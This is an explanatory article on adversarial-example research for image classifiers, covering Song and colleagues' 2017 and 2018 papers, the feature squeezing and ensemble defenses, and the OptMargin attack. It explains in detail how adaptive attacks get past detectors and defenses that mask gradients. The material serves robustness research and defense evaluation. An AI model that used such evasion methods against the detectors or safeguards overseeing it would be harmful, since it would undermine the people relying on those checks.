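# Dawn Song's studies of defenses against adversarial examples, and why weak defenses fail

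## Adversarial examples and the attacker who knows the defense

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly to make a machine-learning model get it wrong, even though the model handled the original correctly. The familiar cases are images, such as one that the security researcher Nicholas Carlini uses in his talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, which any person would call a cat but an image classifier labels "guacamole". Speech recognizers and other neural networks have the same weakness, which matters most where a wrong answer does damage, as in a self-driving car.

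Suppose a classifier F correctly assigns the label y to an input x, so that F(x) = y. An adversarial example is a nearby input x′ that F misclassifies. An untargeted attack succeeds if F outputs any wrong label. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses the wrong label beforehand and must make F output it, which usually takes a larger change to x.

Researchers had proposed many defenses by 2017, but Warren He, James Wei, Xinyun Chen, Carlini and Dawn Song, all then at the University of California, Berkeley, judged in *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) that none was strong. They also found that combining weak defenses did not make a strong one. Song, a professor of computer science at Berkeley with a background in security, co-wrote two later papers on the same problem. In 2018 Warren He, Bo Li and Song broke a defense that takes a vote over a small region around an image, and proposed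 a detector that looks further out. In 2019 Zhuolin Yang, Bo Li, Pin-Yu Chen and Song proposed a detector for altered speech, which other researchers defeated in 2020. Song's name comes last on all three papers, the place computer scientists usually give to the senior researcher.

### How an attacker finds the change

Carlini says in *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, "If you can train your model, you can attack your model." Training a network means repeatedly computing how its error would respond to a small change in each parameter (the gradient) and adjusting every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the error. An attacker uses the same method to change the pixels of an image instead of the parameters.

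He and colleagues used a version of this that Carlini and David Wagner had published shortly before. It searches for the image x′ that minimizes

loss(x′) = ‖x′ − x‖² + c · J(F(x′), y)

where F(x′) now stands for the model's raw scores, one for each class. The term ‖x′ − x‖² squares the change to each pixel and adds up the squares, so it pulls the image back toward the original. J is a penalty that stays high until the model makes the error the attacker wants. The label y is the true one in an untargeted attack and the chosen wrong one in a targeted attack.

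Carlini and Wagner tried several forms of J. A simple one for targeted attacks is the highest score among the other classes minus the score of the target class, or zero if the target class is already ahead. Suppose the cat picture scores 9 for "cat" and 2 for "guacamole". The penalty is then 7, and each step changes the pixels to narrow that gap. Once "guacamole" scores highest, the penalty is zero and only the distortion term is left to reduce. The image then moves back toward the original until it is just past the decision boundary, the surface in the space of inputs where the model's answer changes.

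The constant c sets how much weight the attack gives to causing the error relative to keeping the distortion small. If c is close to zero, the search leaves the image unchanged and the attack fails. If c is very large, the search may settle on almost any change that causes the error, however much it distorts the image. The attacker therefore tries a range of values and keeps the smallest one that still produces the error.

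The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is much cruder. It computes a single gradient, notes for each pixel only whether brightening or darkening it would raise the model's error, and moves every pixel by the same fixed amount ε in that direction:

x′ = x + ε · sign(gradient of the error at x)

FGSM needs one pass through the network and back, while the searches that He and colleagues ran took up to three minutes per image. It is faster but less reliable, because it depends on the gradient at the starting point holding for the whole step. Often the gradient changes along the way, and the step lands somewhere the model still classifies correctly, even though a smaller, better-aimed change would have worked. Resisting FGSM alone is therefore weak evidence that a defense works.

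### Measuring the distortion

The 2017 experiments used two standard sets of small images. MNIST contains grayscale handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels, or 784 values each. CIFAR-10 contains color photographs in ten classes, each 32 by 32 pixels with three color values per pixel, or 3,072 values in all. He and colleagues scaled every value to between 0 and 1 and reported distortion as the L2 distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

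Dividing an L2 distortion by the square root of the number of values in the image gives the root-mean-square (RMS) change, a typical change per value, which is easier to interpret. The largest average distortion the team needed on MNIST was 4.76, against a detector that combines two defenses. An MNIST image has 784 values, so the RMS change is 4.76 / 28 = 0.17, or about 43 of the 255 steps between black and white. On CIFAR-10, the attack on the same kind of detector needed an average distortion of 0.601. Those images have 3,072 values, so the RMS change is 0.601 / 55.4 = 0.011, or under 3 of 255 brightness levels. The paper calls both distortions small. That is plainly right for the CIFAR-10 photographs, but a person can see a change of 43 levels in the MNIST digits, although the digits stay legible.

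RMS also does not measure how the change is spread over the image. Turning about 23 pixels of a digit from pure black to pure white gives the same L2 distance, 4.76, as shifting all 784 pixels by 0.17.

Much of the later literature instead uses the L-infinity distance, which is the largest change to any single value. FGSM sets this distance directly by moving every pixel by ε. If no value moves by more than ε, the L2 distance is at most ε times the square root of the number of values. The usual limit for CIFAR-10 is 8/255, which allows an L2 distance of up to 1.74. By comparison, He and colleagues needed an average L2 distance of only 0.214 to make one undefended CIFAR-10 classifier fail. The conversion is very loose in the other direction, since an L2 distance of 0.601 could also come from changing a single color value by 153 levels and leaving the rest unchanged.

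The distortion an attack finds is only an upper bound on the distortion needed, whichever distance measure is used. If a search finds an adversarial example at distance 4.76, the nearest one is at 4.76 or closer, and a better search may well find it. So when an attack needs more distortion against a defended model than against an undefended one, the defense may either have pushed the adversarial examples further away or have made them harder for that particular attack to find.

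### What the attacker knows

Only a serious attack on the defense can show which of the two explanations is right, and the result depends on what the attacker knows. Warren He and colleagues distinguish a static attacker, who runs existing methods against the model without accounting for any defense, from an adaptive attacker, who knows the defense and designs the attack around it. They also assume white-box access, meaning that the attacker knows the architecture, the parameters and the defenses in place.

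White-box access is a less generous assumption than it may sound, because adversarial examples tend to transfer. An example made against one model often fools another, even one with a different architecture or different training data. An attacker who cannot see inside a system can therefore train a substitute model, attack that, and use the resulting examples against the original system. This means that keeping a model secret protects it less than one would expect.

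Researchers have a reason to test new defenses against static attackers, since the attack code already exists and works, while designing an adaptive attack means spending weeks trying to break their own idea. The habit has continued since the papers discussed here. *Agentic AI Security* (2025), a survey of attacks on AI agents, reports that many machine learning defenses still fail soon after their release, mainly because nobody had tested them thoroughly against adaptive attacks.

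Some defenses try to make the model classify altered images correctly. A detector has the more modest goal of flagging suspicious inputs so that the system can refuse to classify them, though it also flags some legitimate ones. A static attacker is especially weak against a detector because nothing in the standard search helps the image avoid detection. An adaptive attacker adds a term for the detector to the loss and looks for an image that the model misclassifies and the detector lets through.

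Some defenses do little more than hide the gradient. One such defense rounds every pixel to pure black or pure white before classification. A tiny change to a gray pixel almost never alters the rounded image, so the gradient is zero nearly everywhere and can't guide a search for adversarial examples, even though they still exist. Warren He and colleagues got around this by leaving the rounding out of the gradient calculation and checking during the search whether the rounded version of the current image had become adversarial.

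An attack that works better than expected without using gradients is a sign of a hidden gradient. For example, a 2020 entry on RobustBench, a public leaderboard of image defenses, replaces the network's usual activation function with one that jumps abruptly. Under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, the model still classified 18.50% of the altered images correctly. Many runs of a gradient-free attack based on random search, along with one gradient attack, lowered that to 7.40%. A tailor-made attack on a different model with the same defense reduced accuracy to 0.16%.

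### Where image defenses stand

In the talk *Challenges for AI Safety in Adversarial Settings* (2023), Song said that attacks had made tremendous progress, that defenses had moved extremely slowly, and that no effective general defense existed. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey Song co-wrote, also points to gaps in the existing defenses for AI agents.

For images the most successful approach so far is adversarial training. At each training step an attack looks for the worst change it can make to the current images within a fixed limit, and the model then learns from those altered images with their correct labels. In symbols, training looks for parameters θ that minimize the average of

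max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(F(x + δ), y)

where L is the model's error and δ is the change. The inner maximum is an attack, so the model faces attacks on its current self throughout training. That makes training expensive, and it protects only against the kind and size of change that the attack was allowed to make.

RobustBench ranks such models by robust accuracy, the share of test images they still classify correctly after an attack. On April 2, 2026, its CIFAR-10 results, for attacks that can change each color value by up to 8/255, included an ordinary network that classified 94.78% of unaltered images correctly but had a robust accuracy of 0.0%. The model from Aleksander Madry and colleagues' 2018 paper, which established adversarial training in its present form, had a robust accuracy of 44.04%. The best model, from 2024, reached 73.71%, and 93.68% on unaltered images. Its developers added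 300 million synthetic images to CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the best robust accuracy was 42.66%.

So an attacker can still change the best CIFAR-10 model's answer on about a fifth of the test images by altering pixels by at most 8 brightness levels. Progress also seems to have stalled. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) counted 98 robust models in this category, none more recent than 2024, though that may partly reflect researchers moving on to other problems. Robustness also reduces accuracy on ordinary images, where Bunzel estimates that these models score on average 7.6 points below normally trained networks of the same or a similar design.

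Even these numbers are upper bounds. AutoAttack is a fixed set of attacks that isn't adapted to each defense, and RobustBench lowers a model's figure when someone finds a better attack. One 2024 model scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would have put it first, but fell to 73.10% under an attack that substitutes smooth approximations for steps with unhelpful gradients. Another model, built on top of an existing robust network, dropped from 71.28% to 64.20% when attackers used adversarial examples made against the underlying network. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, say that progress has been slow even on small changes to images, and that insufficiently rigorous evaluations have often held it back.

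Certified methods prove, for a given image, that no change within a set distance can alter the model's answer. One way is to compute how the whole range of permitted pixel values passes through the network, layer by layer, and check that the correct class wins in the worst case. Such proofs give a lower bound on robust accuracy that holds against any future attack. RobustBench includes one certified model, from 2020, with a provable robust accuracy of 32.24%. Its accuracy under AutoAttack is 32.64%, so the true figure lies within a range of less than half a percentage point. No purely empirical defense can offer that precision. But the model is small and classifies only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue that certification still faces significant obstacles to serious practical use, and that the word "guaranteed" may itself create a security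 risk by leading users to expect more than the proof covers.

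## Combining weak defenses: the 2017 experiments and later tests

Security engineers often layer imperfect protections, because one may stop an attack that another misses. If this also worked against adversarial examples, a few weak defenses could together do the job of a strong one. Warren He and colleagues tested three such combinations. Two of them, feature squeezing and specialists+1, were published designs whose inventors had chosen components to cover one another's weaknesses. The third combined three detectors that were not designed to work together.

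For each dataset, the team drew 100 test images at random and dropped the ones the model already misclassified. They then ran adaptive, white-box versions of the optimization attack on the rest, rewriting the loss to suit each defense. They used the network designs from each defense's paper, so the undefended baselines differ between experiments.

### Feature squeezing

Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, observe that images carry far more detail than a classifier needs, and that an attacker can exploit the excess. "Squeezing" an image removes some of that detail. One method rounds each color value to one of a few levels (2ᵇ levels for b bits), so at 1 bit each pixel of a handwritten digit becomes black or white. The other is a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the median of its neighborhood. Rounding removes small changes to many pixels, while the filter removes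 large changes to a few isolated pixels, so the two should complement each other.

The detector runs the classifier on the image as it came, on the rounded version and on the smoothed version. Each run gives a list of class probabilities, and the detector compares two lists p and q by adding up their differences:

‖p − q‖₁ = Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

The result is 0 for identical lists and 2 for lists that put all their weight on different classes. If the largest difference between any two of the three lists exceeds a threshold, the detector flags the image. An ordinary picture of a cat should still look like a cat after squeezing, whereas an adversarial example should lose its effect. This worked well against static attackers. In one of the inventors' early tests, which used an even mix of ordinary images and adversarial examples, the detector judged 99.74% of the images correctly.

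An adaptive attacker needs an image that the model misclassifies in the same way in all three versions. He and colleagues therefore ran two copies of the classifier during the search, one on the image and one on its smoothed version, and followed the gradients of both equally. They applied rounding only when checking the result, because rounding hides the gradient. They kept an image only if its largest difference was below 0.3076, the threshold that had worked best for the defense's inventors on MNIST.

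The attack succeeded on every image. On MNIST, it needed an average distortion of 1.38 without a defense and 4.76 against the full detector. Most of the increase came from rounding to 1 bit, which raised the distortion to 3.86 by itself. Rounding to 2 bits raised it to 1.69, and rounding to 3 bits to 1.43. The median filter did not help. The attack needed a distortion of 1.29 against a filter of 3 by 3 pixels and 0.612 against a filter of 5 by 5 pixels, both less than with no defense.

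On CIFAR-10, the average distortion was 0.214 without a defense, 0.205 with a median filter, and 0.945 with rounding to 3 bits, but only 0.601 against the full detector. The altered photographs even scored as less suspicious than the originals, with an average difference of 0.168 against 0.225.

If these numbers are accurate, adding a second defense made the first one weaker, and He and colleagues cite them as evidence that a combination isn't always stronger than its strongest part. But the figure of 0.945 for rounding alone probably reflects a poor search. When an image gets past the full detector, rounding changes its class probabilities by less than 0.3076 in total. If the wrong class leads the right one by more than 0.3076, rounding can't reverse their order, so the model gets the rounded image wrong too. Such an image therefore also defeats rounding alone, and the distortion needed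 for that can't be much more than 0.601. Against rounding alone, the search had only the unrounded model's gradient to guide it. The smoothed copy in the later attack may have steered the search toward changes that survive processing in general.

The same problem could affect the MNIST figures, so the 23% gap between 3.86 and 4.76 does not reliably measure what the combination adds. The attacks do show that adversarial examples exist at the reported distances.

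### Specialists and joined detectors

Specialists+1, by Mahdieh Abbasi and Christian Gagné, combines one generalist network trained on all ten classes with twenty specialists, each trained on only some of them. For each class, Abbasi and Gagné listed the classes it was most often mistaken for under FGSM attacks, including enough to cover 80% of the errors. They trained one specialist on the listed classes and another on the rest, so exactly one specialist in each of the ten pairs covers any given class.

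If the generalist and all ten specialists that cover a class choose that class, the system averages their eleven outputs and reports high confidence. Otherwise it averages the outputs of all 21 networks. Their disagreement lowers the confidence, which marks the image as suspicious. The idea is that an attacker can fool some of the networks but not all of them at once.

He and colleagues picked a random wrong class t for each image and added up the penalties for every network that knows it:

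loss(x′) = ‖x′ − x‖² + c · Σ J(Fⱼ(x′), t)

They kept only adversarial images that the ensemble assigned to the target class t with confidence above 0.999708, its average on ordinary images. The attack again succeeded on every image, with an average distortion of 3.87, compared with 3.65 for a single network. Both figures are well above 1.38 because the attacker had to produce a particular wrong answer with high confidence. The single network had to reach a confidence of only 0.998951, so the ensemble's stricter requirement may explain part of the 6% gap. The team ran the test only on MNIST because the inventors' CIFAR-10 networks were too inaccurate to be confident about ordinary images.

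The third combination used three recent detectors for CIFAR-10. Gong and colleagues had trained a second network to tell original images from adversarial ones. Metzen and colleagues had done the same, but gave theirs the activations of the classifier's inner layers instead of the image. Feinman and colleagues had estimated how common an input's activations in the classifier's last hidden layer are among ordinary images. Carlini and Wagner had already found that each detector only slightly increases the distortion needed to fool the classifier and evade detection.

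The combined system flags an image if any of the three detectors does. Let Dⱼ(x) be the score of detector j, which is positive when it flags the image. The maximum of the three scores, D(x), is then positive exactly when at least one of them is. He and colleagues turned this into an ordinary classifier by adding an eleventh class, "adversarial", with the score

(D(x) + 1) · (highest score among the ten real classes)

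Suppose the leading class scores 9. The extra, eleventh class scores 13.5 and wins if D(x) is 0.5, but scores 4.5 and loses if D(x) is −0.5. The existing attack then works without further changes, as long as it targets a wrong class other than the eleventh. The average distortion rose from 0.11 to 0.18, and even the higher figure is an RMS change of less than one brightness level out of 255. Warren He and colleagues write that the strongest single detector required nearly as much distortion, but they don't give separate figures for the three detectors.

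| Combination | Dataset | Baseline | Strongest part | Whole |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Feature squeezing | MNIST | 1.38 | 3.86 (1-bit color) | 4.76 |
| Feature squeezing | CIFAR-10 | 0.214 | 0.945 (3-bit color) | 0.601 |
| Specialists+1, targeted | MNIST | 3.65 | not given | 3.87 |
| Three joined detectors | CIFAR-10 | 0.11 | not given | 0.18 |

*Average L2 distortion of successful adversarial examples. The baseline is a single network without the defense.*

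### Do the parts fail together?

Warren He and colleagues suspected that transfer made the attacker's job easier. To check, they generated adversarial examples against each of the three detectors separately and counted how many also fooled the other two.

| Made against | Fools Gong | Fools Metzen | Fools Feinman |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gong | 100% | 43% | 96% |
| Metzen | 51% | 100% | 92% |
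| Feinman | 21% | 18% | 100% |

Feinman's detector is the weakest. Almost all adversarial examples that fool one of the other two detectors also fool it, but examples made against it seldom fool the others. Examples made against one of the two stronger detectors fool the other only about half the time. An attacker who targeted only Metzen's detector would get past all three with at most 51% of the images.

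So transfer can't be the whole explanation, and the attack on the combined system doesn't depend on it. Because D(x) is a maximum, each step of the search targets whichever detector currently gives the highest score. The attacker needs only one nearby image that satisfies all the conditions at once, and can adjust 3,072 color values to find it.

Some simplified geometry shows why meeting extra conditions can require only a modestly larger change to an image. Suppose the decision boundaries near the image are flat, and that fooling one network takes a change of length a while fooling another takes a change of length b in a perpendicular direction. Fooling both takes a change of length √(a² + b²), so two equally hard networks require a change 1.41 times as long as one does, and eleven require a change 3.3 times as long. Against the eleven networks that must agree in specialists+1, the measured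 factor was only 1.06. This suggests that nearly the same change fools all of them, so shared weaknesses may explain that result better than they explain the result for the detectors. A combination would require a much larger change only if the directions that fool its parts opposed each other.

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact formula for two defenses that face the same inputs. If a share p₁ of the inputs gets past one defense, a share p₂ gets past the other, and ρ is the correlation between their failures, then the share that gets past both is

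p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose two defenses each miss 30% of attacks. If their failures are independent (ρ = 0), 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of attacks get through both. If their failures have a correlation of ρ = 0.6, another 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 12.6% get through, for a total of about 22%. Correlation therefore reduces the benefit of a second defense, but removes it only if the two always fail together, in which case the full 30% get through.

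The formula holds for a fixed set of inputs, and the correlation depends on those inputs as much as on the defenses. In the transfer experiment, every example made against Gong's detector gets past it, so p₁ = 1, the second term vanishes, and the share that also gets past Metzen's is 43%. An attacker who optimizes against both detectors isn't limited to that set and can search for inputs that both miss. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that failure rates measured one defense at a time don't predict how well the combined system will work, which may be better or worse than those rates suggest. Of the seven layered language-model safeguards they measured, one provided nearly all the protection, and the others tended to fail on the same requests, largely because some requests are easier to get answered than others.

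### The conclusion and the replies

He and colleagues concluded that defenses should be tested with strong attacks, not FGSM alone, and that the attacks should be adaptive. Their conclusion about combining defenses is more limited than their title, "Ensembles of Weak Defenses are not Strong". They write that combining weak defenses "does not automatically improve the robustness" of a system, and that future work may find a combination that does. Their three examples, tested on two sets of small images, can't support a broader conclusion. They also advise choosing parts that cover each other's weaknesses, although feature squeezing and specialists+1 were already attempts to do that.

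The two teams behind the feature squeezing results exchanged code, and Xu and colleagues ran the adaptive attack on their own MNIST model. Their detection threshold of 0.0029 was much stricter, about a hundredth of the earlier one, but still flagged only 4% of ordinary images. The untargeted attack succeeded on 68% of the images, down from 100%, and the two targeted versions succeeded on 44% and 24%. This is a fair correction, since the 2017 attack had faced an early and lenient version of the detector, but the stricter version still failed against most untargeted attacks.

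They also object to the size of the changes. The attack could alter any pixel by any amount, and the largest change to a single pixel averaged 0.79 on a scale from 0 to 1. When they clipped every change to 0.3, a common limit for MNIST, the untargeted attack succeeded on 1% of the images and the targeted ones on none. But a fair test of that limit would search within it from the start. A search that keeps the L2 distance small can still make large changes to a few pixels, and clipping those changes afterward undoes the attack.

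Even so, 1-bit rounding may really be hard to beat on MNIST under such a limit. Most pixels in these digits are close to pure black or pure white, and a change of 0.3 can't push them across the cutoff at 0.5. Photographs have many more intermediate values, so this advantage wouldn't carry over to them.

Xu and colleagues also proposed making the cutoff random, so that an attacker can't know which way a pixel will round. They drew it from a normal distribution with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.0625, which reduced the success of the untargeted attack from 68% to 17%. They then tested an attacker who anticipates this and optimizes against cutoffs of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 together. The success rate rose to 46.5%, but the average L2 distortion of the successful images grew from 2.80 to 3.63, and many of them looked suspicious or unrecognizable. The two averages cover different sets of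 successful images, so the 30% increase is only a rough measure of how much more distortion the attack needed.

### Would more defenses help?

Meng, Su and colleagues (2020) argue in *Ensembles of Many Diverse Weak Defenses can be Strong* that the 2017 paper's ensembles were weak because they contained fewer than three defenses. That is wrong for two of the three ensembles, since the joined system had three detectors and specialists+1 had 21 networks. The 2020 paper's own system, ATHENA, combines the answers of 72 weak defenses for MNIST, for instance by majority vote. Each defense is a network trained on images altered by one particular transformation, such as a rotation, a shift or added noise.

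Ensembles can be much more accurate than the undefended model against static attackers, but some static examples are very easy to defend against. On the strongest FGSM examples, the undefended model was right 11% of the time, while ensembles could exceed 75%. The strongest Carlini and Wagner examples cut the undefended model's accuracy to 13%, but the worst of the 72 weak defenses classified 93% of them correctly by itself. Those examples targeted a different network, and almost any transformation undid them, so they are little evidence for combining defenses.

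Meng and colleagues also tried a white-box attack. It repeatedly picks a random network that it has not yet fooled and takes a single FGSM step against it, until it has fooled 65 of the 72 networks or reached its distortion limit. With a low limit, the majority vote stayed above 90% accuracy. With the highest limit, accuracy fell to 6%, but the average change was then 85% as large as the image, measured in L2. Each adversarial image took about ten minutes to generate, and an existing detector caught 90% of them.

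The attack is crude, so the heavy distortion and long running time may reflect its weakness more than the strength of the defense. A step against one network can undo progress against another, and every step moves all the pixels by a tenth of the full range. The attack also did nothing to avoid the detector. A more natural test would add up the penalties for all 72 networks, as He and colleagues had done for eleven, and take many small steps.

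Ensembles nonetheless remained popular. In slides for a 2018 talk on feature squeezing, Xu and colleagues list the top four entries in a 2017 competition to defend image classifiers. Three of the entries combined several models, and according to the slides, none of the four was robust against an adaptive attacker.

### Tests from 2020 and 2024

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) included three newer ensembles in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, a wider study of published defenses. All three had reported results on CIFAR-10, and each used a different method meant to make its networks differ from one another.

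One ensemble had each network answer a different yes-or-no question about the classes, then matched the pattern of answers to a code for each class. Its inventors had reported 57% accuracy under attack when each pixel could change by at most 0.031, about 8/255. Their attack had numerical problems because the implementation applied several logarithms in a row. Tramèr and colleagues removed the unnecessary steps and targeted each wrong class in turn from several starting points, which reduced the accuracy to under 5%.

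The training method for another ensemble rewarded the networks for spreading their probabilities differently over the wrong classes. Its reported accuracy was 48% at a limit of 0.01, but the original attack had stopped too early, after ten steps. Tripling the step size lowered the accuracy to 26%, and running 250 steps lowered it to 10%. Repeated attempts and a second type of attack lowered it to 0%.

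The third, EMPIR, takes a majority vote among three networks that compute with different numerical precision. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the three networks' class probabilities and attacked the average. This doesn't exactly match a majority vote, which needs only two of the three networks, and they had expected to have to refine the attack, but it still reduced the accuracy to 1.5%. They cited the 2017 paper and concluded that "ensembles of weak defenses still appear weak".

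A 2024 defense called "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" builds the ensemble inside a single network. It feeds in noisy copies of the image at several resolutions, makes a prediction from each of several inner layers, and merges the predictions with a rule designed to ignore outliers. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) trained it with the inventors' code in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*. It scored 62% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack at the usual limit of 8/255.

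The merging rule hid the gradient. Zhang and colleagues replaced it with a plain average, found adversarial examples for that simpler model and tried them on the real one, which lowered its CIFAR-10 accuracy to 33%. Averaging the gradient over many random draws of the noise, with some tuning, lowered accuracy to 11% on CIFAR-10 and 14% on CIFAR-100. These figures come from 100 test images, but the drop is far larger than the sampling error.

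The first version of their report overstated the attack's success because a bug let the attack change images by ten times the limit. Stanislav Fort, one of the defense's inventors, found the bug. For the corrected version, the team saved the altered images to disk and used a separate script to check them against the original images and the original defense.

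## Looking at the region around an input: an attack and a detector from 2018

A defense can also use a single network to classify many slightly altered copies of an image and return the most common answer. Xiaoyu Cao and Neil Zhenqiang Gong call this region classification in *Mitigating Evasion Attacks to Deep Neural Networks via Region-based Classification* (2017). They choose the copies at random from a cube around the image, so that no pixel value differs from the original by more than a radius r. Warren He, Bo Li and Song broke this defense in *Decision Boundary Analysis of Adversarial Examples* (2018) and then looked for a better way to use the region around an image.

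### Why a vote corrects ordinary attacks

Because the optimization attack stops just past the decision boundary, a small random change has a good chance of moving the image back to the correct side. To check this, Cao and Gong altered a handwritten 0 so that the network misclassified it as each of the other nine digits, then sampled 10,000 points around each altered image. For most of the altered images, the network classified the majority of those points as 0. If the boundary were flat, slightly fewer than half of the points would fall on the correct side, so a majority suggests that the misclassified region around these images is narrow.

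Larger tests supported the result from that one digit. With 1,000 points per vote, the success rate of the targeted L2 attack fell from 100% to 0.2% on MNIST and 2.6% on CIFAR-10.

The value of r must be large enough for the vote to correct many adversarial examples, but not so large that the cube extends into other classes and the vote misclassifies more ordinary images. Cao and Gong increased r in steps of 0.01 as long as the vote remained at least as accurate as the plain network on 5,000 held-out ordinary images. They settled on 0.3 for MNIST and 0.02, or about 5 of 255 brightness levels, for CIFAR-10. The defense therefore did not reduce accuracy on ordinary images, which was one of its attractions.

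They also considered an attacker who knows about the vote. Since a majority vote has no usable gradient, they assumed this attacker would have to fool the plain network and then amplify the change. Doubling the change gave a 64% success rate on MNIST, and multiplying it by 2.8 gave 85% on CIFAR-10. Larger factors worked less well because they pushed the image past the target class and into another one.

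Those attacks were targeted. In the same paper, an untargeted attacker who tried several confidence margins and kept the smallest change that fooled the vote succeeded on every image. The average L2 distortion rose only from 1.35 to 1.58 on MNIST and from 0.11 to 0.19 on CIFAR-10.

### The OptMargin attack

He, Li and Song attacked the vote directly. The vote itself has no usable gradient, but the network's scores on each shifted copy do. Their attack, OptMargin, treats 20 copies as an ensemble and adds up the penalties, much as the 2017 attack had done for specialists+1. It minimizes

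‖x′ − x‖² + c · Σ J(F(x′ + vᵢ), y)

where the sum runs over 20 shifts vᵢ. Nineteen of them are random, mutually perpendicular and equally long. The last is zero, so the unshifted image must fool the network too. J is the correct class's lead over the next-best class, or zero once another class is ahead. The shifts stay the same throughout the search, which keeps the optimization stable.

The shifts had an RMS size of 0.3 on MNIST and 8 brightness levels on CIFAR-10. A random point in the defense's cube is typically much closer to the center, at an RMS distance of about r/√3, or 0.17 on MNIST and 2.9 levels on CIFAR-10. OptMargin therefore required images to stay misclassified at greater distances than the vote typically sampled. It used only 19 directions in a space of 784 or 3,072 dimensions, but images that stayed misclassified in those directions usually stayed misclassified in others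 too.

| Images | MNIST distortion | MNIST accuracy | CIFAR-10 distortion | CIFAR-10 accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | none | 99% | none | 93% |
| Minimal-distortion attack | 0.073 | 95% | 0.82 | 71% |
| OptMargin | 0.158 | 1% | 1.13 | 5% |
| FGSM | 0.219 | 16% | 8.00 | 16% |

*Accuracy of region classification on 100 images per dataset. Distortion is the average RMS change of successful examples, on a scale of 0 to 1 for MNIST and 0 to 255 for CIFAR-10.*

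The minimal-distortion attack is the usual Carlini and Wagner search. Beating the vote on CIFAR-10 took an extra third of a brightness level, too little to see. The MNIST change, about 40 of 255 levels, is visible. Adding adversarial training to the vote helped little, and accuracy under OptMargin was 10% on MNIST and 5% on CIFAR-10.

He, Li and Song compare OptMargin with a high-confidence version of the older attack, which needed an RMS distortion of 0.214 on MNIST and 2.86 on CIFAR-10. That comparison favors OptMargin, because the older attack used the same very large confidence margin for every image. With margins tuned to each image, Cao and Gong's untargeted attack raised the distortion by 17% on MNIST, compared with 116% for OptMargin. On CIFAR-10, their attack raised it by 73%, compared with 37% for OptMargin. These comparisons are rough because the networks differ, but they suggest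 that the vote was weak against more than one kind of attack.

### Mapping the decision boundaries

Enlarging the cube would not have fixed the defense, because voting over a larger cube would start to misclassify ordinary images. He, Li and Song instead measured the shape of the region around an image. Starting from the image, they moved in a random direction in small steps until the network's prediction changed, then recorded the distance and the new class. They used 1,000 perpendicular directions on CIFAR-10 and 784 on MNIST, where they moved both forward and backward along each direction, for 1,568 measurements per image.

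A very small step in most directions from a minimal-distortion example leads back to the correct class, which is why the vote works so well on these images. For OptMargin examples, the median distance to a boundary is greater than the vote's sampling distance, so many of the sampled copies are still misclassified. Ordinary images are generally even farther from a boundary, but on MNIST the ranges overlap so much that no single cutoff on the minimum or median distance separates them from OptMargin examples.

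He, Li and Song also compare the neighboring classes by "purity", the share of directions that lead to the most common neighboring class, or to the two or three most common. Purity is especially high around minimal-distortion examples, where one class lies in nearly every direction. Ordinary images tend to have more varied neighboring classes, and OptMargin examples are much closer to them in this respect than minimal-distortion examples are.

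Ordinary images can still be close to a boundary. Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *The Odds are Odd*, measured the distance to the nearest boundary in any direction and found an average of 0.27 for natural images and 0.37 for adversarial ones. The two results are compatible because of the number of dimensions. In a space of 3,072 dimensions, a random direction is almost parallel to a flat boundary, so reaching the boundary that way typically takes about 55 times the shortest distance. A gradient search can therefore easily find a boundary very close to an ordinary image that random sampling would almost never find.

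### The detector and the examples it missed

He, Li and Song trained a small neural network to tell ordinary images from adversarial ones using only the sorted distances and the purity for the top one, two and three classes. For MNIST, they trained it on 8,000 pairs of images and tested it on 2,000 others. For CIFAR-10, they trained it on only 350 pairs and tested it on 100 others.

| Classifier | Detector trained on | Ordinary images flagged | Minimal-distortion missed | OptMargin missed |
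| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, normal | Minimal-distortion | 1.0% | 1.0% | 74.1% |
| MNIST, normal | OptMargin | 9.6% | 0.6% | 7.2% |
| MNIST, adversarially trained | Minimal-distortion | 2.6% | 2.0% | 39.8% |
| MNIST, adversarially trained | OptMargin | 10.3% | 0.4% | 14.5% |
| CIFAR-10, normal | Minimal-distortion | 5.3% | 3.2% | 56.8% |
| CIFAR-10, normal | OptMargin | 8.4% | 7.4% | 5.3% |
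| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained | Minimal-distortion | 0.0% | 2.4% | 51.8% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained | OptMargin | 3.6% | 0.0% | 1.2% |

The paper's main accuracy figure, 90.4%, comes from the second row, where the highest of the three error rates is 9.6%. A system with that detector would reject about one in ten ordinary MNIST images.

The first row is more important for judging the method. A detector trained on minimal-distortion examples made errors on only 1.0% of those examples and 1.0% of ordinary images. If the team had tested it only on that attack, they could have reported 99% accuracy. But it missed 74.1% of OptMargin examples, and the other three detectors trained on the weaker attack missed between 40% and 57%. OptMargin was designed to beat the vote, and it gets past the detector only as a side effect of placing images further from the boundary.

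Training on OptMargin examples fixes that failure, but the new error rates again measure performance against an attack used in training. He, Li and Song did not run an adaptive attack on their detector. They call it "an open question" whether attackers could produce examples whose surroundings look more like those of ordinary images.

The FGSM results suggest that attackers could evade the detector. FGSM examples have larger distortions and lie further from the boundaries. Even a detector trained on them missed 12.8% on MNIST and 32.9% on CIFAR-10, where it also flagged 20.0% of ordinary images. In a preliminary test on ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes, it missed 41% and flagged 39% of ordinary images, which is little better than guessing. An adaptive attacker could start by lengthening OptMargin's shifts to push the image further from the boundary, then check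 whether the detector still flags it.

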